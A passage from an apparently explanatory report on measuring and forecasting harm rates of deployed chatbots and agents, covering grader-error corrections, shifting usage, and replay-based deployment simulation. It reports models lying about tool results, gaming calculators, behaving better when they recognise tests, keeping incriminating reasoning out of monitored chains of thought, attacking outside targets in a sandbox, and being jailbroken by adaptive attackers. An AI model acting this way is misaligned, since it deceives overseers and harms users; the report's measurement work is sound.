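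where $\bar{y}_s$ and $\bar{g}_s$ are the averages in the hand-labelled sample and $\bar{g}$ is the grader's average over all traffic. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best value here is 0.26, which is also the share of flags that are correct.

The first four rows follow from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen. The paper also tests the methods on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The methods could use only a tenth of the 414 to 494 votes in each comparison. The graders' raw results were sometimes so biased that their 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The tuned intervals contained it about as often as they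 should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan–Gladen's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information about the win rate.

### Sampling gains and estimation gains

Fisch and colleagues extended prediction-powered inference to strata in 2024. With $W_k$ as stratum $k$'s share of the traffic, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{R} = \sum_k W_k\left[\bar{y}_{k,s} + b_k\,(\bar{g}_k - \bar{g}_{k,s})\right]$$

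The factor $b_k$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ but can differ between strata. If the strata are the flagged and unflagged conversations, the grader's label is constant within each stratum, so the difference in round brackets is zero and the method reduces to ordinary stratified sampling. In the table, stratifying in proportion to size gives the same 5.5 as tuning because both methods use the same information from the grader.

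Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used three sets of human preferences between AI replies, and human judgments of whether 19 question-answering systems had supported their answers with evidence. All the human labels already existed, so the researchers could reveal only a quarter of them and compare each method's estimate with the result from all the labels.

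Sorting the items into ten groups by the grader's score and sampling from each group in proportion to its size captured most of the benefit. Without the groups, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data. Fitted corrections reduced the error by 4% to 38% without the groups, but with the groups, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the hidden labels, reduced it by only 1.0% to 5.3%.

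Moving labels towards groups where the grader's scores implied more uncertainty was riskier. It lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one. In that system's top group, the grader was almost certain that every answer had support, so the group got five labels instead of 25. People judged that only 77% of the answers had support.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups and no further correction. But the outcomes they studied were common, and allocation matters far more when a harm is rare. In the invented week, Neyman allocation reduces the standard error from 5.5 to 2.2 by sending about 8,700 of the 100,000 labels to flagged conversations, which are only 0.13% of the traffic. The other 91,300 go to unflagged conversations, where people would find three or four missed cases on average, each representing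 about 1,100 missed cases in the full traffic.

Facebook was combining classifier scores with human labels before language models became common graders. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe policies for which one item in 10,000 to one in 100,000 breaks the rules. Reviewers could label only about 1,000 items per policy per day, and on many days they found no violations. The system sorts content into $K$ score groups and estimates the violation rate in a group with $n$ labels and $v$ violations as

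$$\frac{v + 1/K}{n + 2/K}$$

This keeps the estimate above zero, and Facebook reported the upper end of the resulting range instead of the middle. The added fractions can largely determine the estimated rate for a group with few labels. For example, with five groups, a group that holds 0.1% of the content and whose only label is harmless gets an estimated harm rate of 14%, which adds 14 per 100,000 to the total.

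### Errors that follow the content

Correcting an overall harm rate for grader errors doesn't correct comparisons between subsets of the data. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, labeled 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already rated. Haiku wrongly flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't use "you" or its variants, and 51% of those that used them four or more times. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

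People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering each other. With each level of reply, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Rewriting "you" in the third person in a subset of the comments removed two-thirds of the distortion. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the distortion larger, and so did letting it reason for longer.

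In that subset, Haiku flagged 65.0% of toxic comments, 18.8% of the others and 22.3% overall. The Rogan–Gladen correction turns the 22.3% into 7.6%, almost exactly the crowd's figure, as expected when the error rates come from the same comments. For a trend, the correction divides the slope by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, here about 0.46. This recovers the true slope only if the error rates are the same at every depth. Haiku's false-positive rate rises with depth, and the division magnifies that rise, so the corrected trend is +2.02 points per level, more than twice the uncorrected one.

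This failure was common. The study simulated the correction with 2,000 human labels for 471 combinations of labeller, dataset and statistic, and in 89% of them the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Human labels sampled with known probabilities worked much better, and 1,000 of them were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

Haiku did not over-flag "you" in a set of chatbot dialogues, so this bias may not affect chatbot traffic. But a developer who compares harm rates by language, subject or conversation length needs to know that the grader errs equally often in each group, and a single overall specificity can't show that. It is safer to hand-label examples from every group the developer plans to compare.

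### When people disagree about what is harmful

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, and Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that there is no disagreement about them. Human reviewers also make plain mistakes. Dobi and colleagues checked reviewers against experts' labels in two policy areas, and found that a majority vote of three reviewers had a lower false-positive rate than a single reviewer, by 1.9 percentage points in one area and 1.3 in the other. Those test items probably included many borderline cases, so reviewers should do better on ordinary traffic. But even if they wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 10,000, they would add 10 per 100,000 to the invented week's rate, and prediction-powered inference would not remove that error.

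Majority votes and better training reduce careless mistakes, but they don't settle the many disputed cases where careful people judge the same words differently. When Pinterest's experts review the model's false positives, they mostly find borderline content that falls just inside the rules, and rarely harmless content.

Reviewers' answers also depend on what they are shown. The original raters in the toxicity study read each comment alone and called 7.2% of one group of replies toxic. Other raters, who also saw the comment being answered, called 1.2% of the same kind of replies toxic. Neither group was necessarily making mistakes. Reviewers of chatbot transcripts could differ just as much depending on whether they read the last exchange or the whole conversation.

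Suppose five reviewers read the same 100,000 conversations. All five call 15 of them harmful, four call another 12 harmful, three another 12, two another 20, and only one reviewer calls another 40 harmful. The harm rate per 100,000 is 15 if all five must agree, 39 by majority vote, and 99 if one reviewer is enough. With more reviewers, the developer could measure each of these rates more precisely, but it would still have to choose which one to use when it defines harm. It can publish the others too.

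## When the model or its users change

After correcting for its graders' mistakes, a developer has a harm rate for a period that is already over. Whoever decides on the release of a new model needs a rate for next month, when both the model and its users may behave differently. Let $D_0(x)$ be the current share of use that consists of prompt $x$, and $p_0(x)$ the current model's chance of giving a harmful reply to it. Let $D_1(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ be the same quantities after the release. The harm rate then changes by

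$$R_1 - R_0 = \sum_x D_0(x)\,\big(p_1(x) - p_0(x)\big) + \sum_x \big(D_1(x) - D_0(x)\big)\,p_1(x)$$

The first sum is the effect of the new model's behaviour on the old model's mix of use. The second is the effect of the change in that mix. Part of the change would happen with any model, for example when the school year starts. The rest is users' response to the new model. People give a more capable model harder tasks, talk longer to a friendlier one, and look for new ways around a new model's safeguards.

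### The same model with a different mix of use

Suppose sensitive conversations double from 1.9% to 3.8% of the invented week's traffic, at the expense of ordinary ones, and the model stays the same. The harm rate becomes

$$0.961 \times 0.0001 + 0.038 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.10 = 0.000576$$

or 57.6 per 100,000 instead of 38.8. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would see a 48% increase and might start looking for a fault in a model that hadn't changed. Smaller shifts matter too. If the sensitive share rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%, the harm rate would still go up by about 5%.

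A changed mix can also hide an improvement. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate in sensitive conversations:

| Harm rate per 100,000 | Sensitive share 1.9% | Sensitive share 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 38.8 | 57.6 |
| New model | 29.3 | 38.6 |

If the release coincides with the doubling, the overall rate goes from 38.8 to 38.6, and the new model seems no better than the old one. A fair comparison uses two rates from the same column, because both are calculated for the same mix. Epidemiologists similarly compare death rates in a retirement town and a university town by applying each town's age-specific rates to a common age structure.

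### Reweighting old conversations to a new mix

If the developer knows the new mix, it can reuse labels from the old period by post-stratifying them to the new shares. Sensitive conversations then get a weight of 2, ordinary ones 0.98 and flagged ones 1. Importance weighting extends this from strata to single prompts:

$$\sum_x D_1(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x D_0(x)\,\frac{D_1(x)}{D_0(x)}\,p(x)$$

Developers can't count how often each exact prompt occurs, but they can use a classifier to estimate the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. They train the classifier on equal numbers of old and new conversations to estimate the probability that a conversation is new. If that probability is $c$ for an old conversation, its weight is $c/(1-c)$, so a probability of 80% gives a weight of 4 and a probability of 20% gives 0.25. The new conversations need no harm labels, so developers can update their estimate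 between rounds of grading.

Like the reweighting of volunteered conversations, this method requires overlap, meaning that $D_0(x)$ must be above zero wherever $D_1(x)$ is. The developer can use the classifier to detect when this condition fails. If the classifier gives 5% of the new conversations a probability near 1 of coming from the new logs, the old logs contain hardly any conversations like them, and the developer should grade that 5% directly.

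Weighting by stratum also relies on each kind of conversation being as risky as before. Suppose the extra sensitive conversations come from people with more serious problems, and the model fails in 2% of them instead of 1%. The true harm rate is then 76.6 per 100,000, but weighting by stratum still gives 57.6.

These methods don't help with a model that nobody has used yet, because the old labels apply only to the old model's replies. Forecasting a new model's harm rate requires new replies.

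### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation, which it published in June 2026, gets those replies by having the new model continue old conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to that message (the prefix) and delete everything after it.
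2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for a model grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

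In the notation above, the method estimates $\sum_x D_0(x)\,p_1(x)$, the new model's harm rate on the old mix of use. This estimate accounts for the change in the model's behaviour but not for either kind of change in use.

The last step is unusual in safety testing because it lets the developer find out whether its forecast was wrong. Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and registered the forecasts publicly. They revised these forecasts in April 2026, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the day after the revision. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

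The researchers compared the method with two that required fewer resources. The first used OpenAI's challenge sets. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted a line through three earlier models' scores and real rates, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a rate. The second assumed that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

### How good the forecasts were

Deployment simulation did best at predicting whether a rate would go up or down. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods made a prediction. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenge sets in seven. Three of the challenge sets' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so the scores predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the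 simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenge sets in seven.

Williams and colleagues' results imply that the simulation predicted the right direction for eight of the 14 smaller changes and the challenge sets for nine, about what guessing would give. Before the release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot, so it can't tell which of its predictions are reliable. A large predicted change helps somewhat, but its direction can still be wrong. In its one miss among the 13 larger changes, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall by a third with GPT-5.2, but the rate rose by two-thirds.

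The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. These are some of those for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns:

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

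The first row is a success, because the rate tripled and the simulation predicted the increase. But the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and GPT-5.2's old rate would have been a much better estimate.

Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change. It was closer for 11 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, which is weak evidence in either direction. The scoring rule weights common misbehaviour most heavily, so the result depends largely on the first three rows of the table.

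Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 comparisons in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is less impressive than it sounds, because that assumption is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11. The simulation did better in only three of the nine comparisons in which the rate changed less.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with real rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates used as forecasts. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

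The simulation predicted rates more accurately than the challenge sets for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). Challenge-set forecasts are especially unreliable when a model fails none of the prompts. GPT-5.4 failed none of those about non-violent wrongdoing, which gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. The researchers do not treat the simulation's better result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the challenge-set forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation had done better for eight of the nine kinds. They also found that they had recorded one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7, and fixing this raised the p-value for the comparison with old rates from 0.20 to 0.66. Both mistakes had favoured their own method, and they published the results from before and after the corrections.

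### Where the errors came from

Once GPT-5.4 had real users, the researchers could replay its own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ replies to prefixes from model $Y$'s traffic. The gap between the real rate and the forecast then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{real rate}}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{\text{real rate}}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}$$

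In the first factor, the model and the conversations are the same on both sides, so any difference comes from the replay environment. For example, the replayed model may have worse access to web search than the real product. The second factor holds the environment fixed and changes only the prefixes. Prefixes from GPT-5.4's traffic include its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, so this factor combines ordinary drift in what people ask with how they respond to the new model.

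The environment mattered more, especially for the largest errors. With a perfect replay environment, the worst of the 20 forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

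That is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But the comparison covers two neighbouring versions of one chatbot, a few months apart, so it doesn't show that the mix of use will matter as little when a product changes more.

Rates also varied considerably while the model stayed nominally the same. In the earlier GPT-5 releases, the median variation in a rate within a deployment was greater than the median difference between successive deployments, although the largest changes occurred between deployments. OpenAI updated its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) during those periods, so users weren't the only cause. Still, this variation is a reason to take prefixes from the most recent traffic. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used GPT-5.2 conversations that ended on 31 January, while the measurement of real rates began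 on 12 March.

### Comparing one simulation with another

A developer can also cancel part of the environment's error. If replaying lowers the measured rate by the same factor for the old model and the new one, that factor drops out of their ratio, and a better forecast is

$$\hat{R}_X = R_Y \times \frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(Y \to Y)}$$

where $R_Y$ is the old model's real rate. For harassment, replaying GPT-5.2's conversations gave 37.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 and 36.5 with GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0. The adjusted forecast is 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4 than the original 36.5. The gain is smaller overall. Applying the formula to all nine kinds of disallowed content lowers the average error (on a logarithmic scale) only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4, and it makes some of the forecasts worse.

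OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report accompanying the model, compares simulations in this way. The cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had also included experimental estimates from representative traffic. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, would produce about as much disallowed content on average as GPT-5.5. Two predicted changes were statistically significant, a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and a fall in bad responses on mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either could be a false alarm, because OpenAI used a lenient threshold that can flag up to one in ten unchanged categories by chance and did not correct for testing several categories at once.

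The replay environment had improved by then. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5, the median rate was within a factor of 1.2 of the real one. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. Comparing forecasts with real rates after release is the best reason to trust the method, and it works only if the developer keeps the old measuring procedure running until the comparison is finished.

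Changes in measurement also make it hard to compare rates from one system card to the next. The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, about a seventh of the real rate that Williams and colleagues had measured for GPT-5.4. The new model may be better, but the figures come from different versions of the pipeline, so they can't be used to tell by how much.

### Tools that depend on the outside world

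A chat reply mostly depends on the conversation, which the developer has on record. A coding agent's actions also depend on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original task. The developer can't simply connect an unreleased model to live systems, because the model might cause the harm the test is meant to detect, such as deleting data or leaking a password.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the result of each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. To make the results realistic, they gave the second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge chose the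 simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

An ending can look realistic and still contain too little or too much misbehaviour, so it matters more that GPT-5.4, replayed on its own tasks, misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. Cases are hard when a new model does something the old one never did, because the record of the original task is then of little use and the second model has to guess what would have happened.

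OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to a release decision. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra's replays had 34 flags and Sol's had 73. If the flags are independent, the difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

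The grader is a more serious concern because it judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought (their written reasoning), and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the grader caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 45% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 for Sol and 76 for Astra. The real gap in detection is probably smaller, because an action like deleting data is visible without the reasoning. An estimate of the grader's sensitivity for each model would show whether Astra took fewer severe actions, which the flag counts alone can't. OpenAI also cautions that results from its employees' tasks do not directly measure safety for outside users.

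### Models that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Models can often distinguish the two, and OpenAI has noted that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. A model that behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test will fail less often in testing than in use, regardless of the sample size and weights.

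Replayed conversations give a model much less evidence that it is being evaluated, because real people wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real use or an evaluation. They searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test. They also looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how somebody would grade or monitor the model.

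| | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Most of the traditional evaluations were identifiable as tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the model misclassified as tests came mostly from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

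The match was worse for Astra's coding tasks. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI checked only the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. That is good evidence about those tasks, but it doesn't show what Astra would have done in the others if it had believed they were real.

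Astra voiced suspicion in about 5,200 replays and Sol in about 1,500, which is enough to affect the comparison. If suspicion had prevented a severe action in one out of every 100 of these replays, then without it Astra would have taken 86 severe actions and Sol 88, and the difference between the models would nearly disappear. The tasks that raised suspicion would have to be about seven times as risky as Sol's average task, which is possible if models grow suspicious mainly when they notice a tempting shortcut. Suspicion can easily hide a rare harm because even a small group of suspicious replays far outnumbers the failures.

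### One reply at a time

Deployment simulation replaces only one reply, so the user never answers the new model. Suppose people in distress exchange four turns on average with the old model and eight with a friendlier new one, and each turn has a 0.2% chance of harm with either model. The replay correctly shows no change in harm per turn, but it misses the rise in the share of these conversations with at least one harmful reply, from about 0.8% to 1.6%.

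The prefix also contains the old model's earlier replies. If those replies were careful from the start, the new model may imitate them and look more careful than it would have if it had written every reply itself. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That may be because successive GPT-5 models drew similar reactions from users, and a model with a very different manner might draw different ones.

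OpenAI tests longer exchanges in its mental-health evaluations, where a simulated user responds to whatever the model says and every reply counts towards the score. It designed those users to be adversarial, so the results don't estimate harm rates in real traffic. A developer could instead start from a random sample of real opening messages and let a simulated user continue each conversation. The developer would then have to show that its simulated users react as real people do.

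### Uses with no past traffic

When a product gets a new feature, the overlap condition fails for replay, as it does for importance weighting. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists new tools, major product changes and world events among the reasons past traffic may not match future use. It also says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

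A more capable model can make new uses possible even without new features. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. This use revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and monitoring. Earlier models tended to give up at obstacles, so logs of their work would contain few examples of what a more persistent model does after meeting one.

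Rare situations cause a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Ordinary coding tasks rarely offer that opportunity, so replaying 54,000 of them provides little evidence about this behavior.

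The best remedy is to release the new model to a small random group of users first. In the invented week, a random 1% of users would provide a million conversations that reflect the new model, its new features and users' reactions to both. The developer can then estimate the new harm rate directly from a random sample of those conversations. The group should be random because people who sign up for early access probably use the product more heavily and for different things. Even with a random group, a week is too short to show how people will use the model once they are familiar with it.

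### Attackers who adapt

Attackers change their methods to defeat a new model, while ordinary users may change their habits because of it. Past traffic is a poor guide to what attackers will do because it contains attacks developed against the old model. For example, attacker models wrote OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected to score lower on them. Astra did much better, partly because its training had made it more robust, but such a set also favours any model the prompts weren't written to defeat.

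Replayed traffic has the same bias. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and the old attacks succeed against the new model 1% of the time. These attacks add 1 per 100,000 to the forecast harm rate. If attackers then find methods that succeed 20% of the time, attacks add 20 per 100,000 to the actual rate, which is about half of the invented week's total. The number of attacks may also grow, because people share methods that work.

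Developers test against attackers who adapt. In OpenAI's multi-turn tests, the attacker reads each answer and adjusts its strategy, and the model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Gray Swan used a similar measure for instructions hidden in web pages and files that an agent reads. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

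These figures depend on the attacker's skill and number of attempts, so the definition of what the test estimates should include both. To convert the figures into a share of all conversations, the developer would also have to know how many people will attack the model and how persistent they will be, which depends on how often they succeed.
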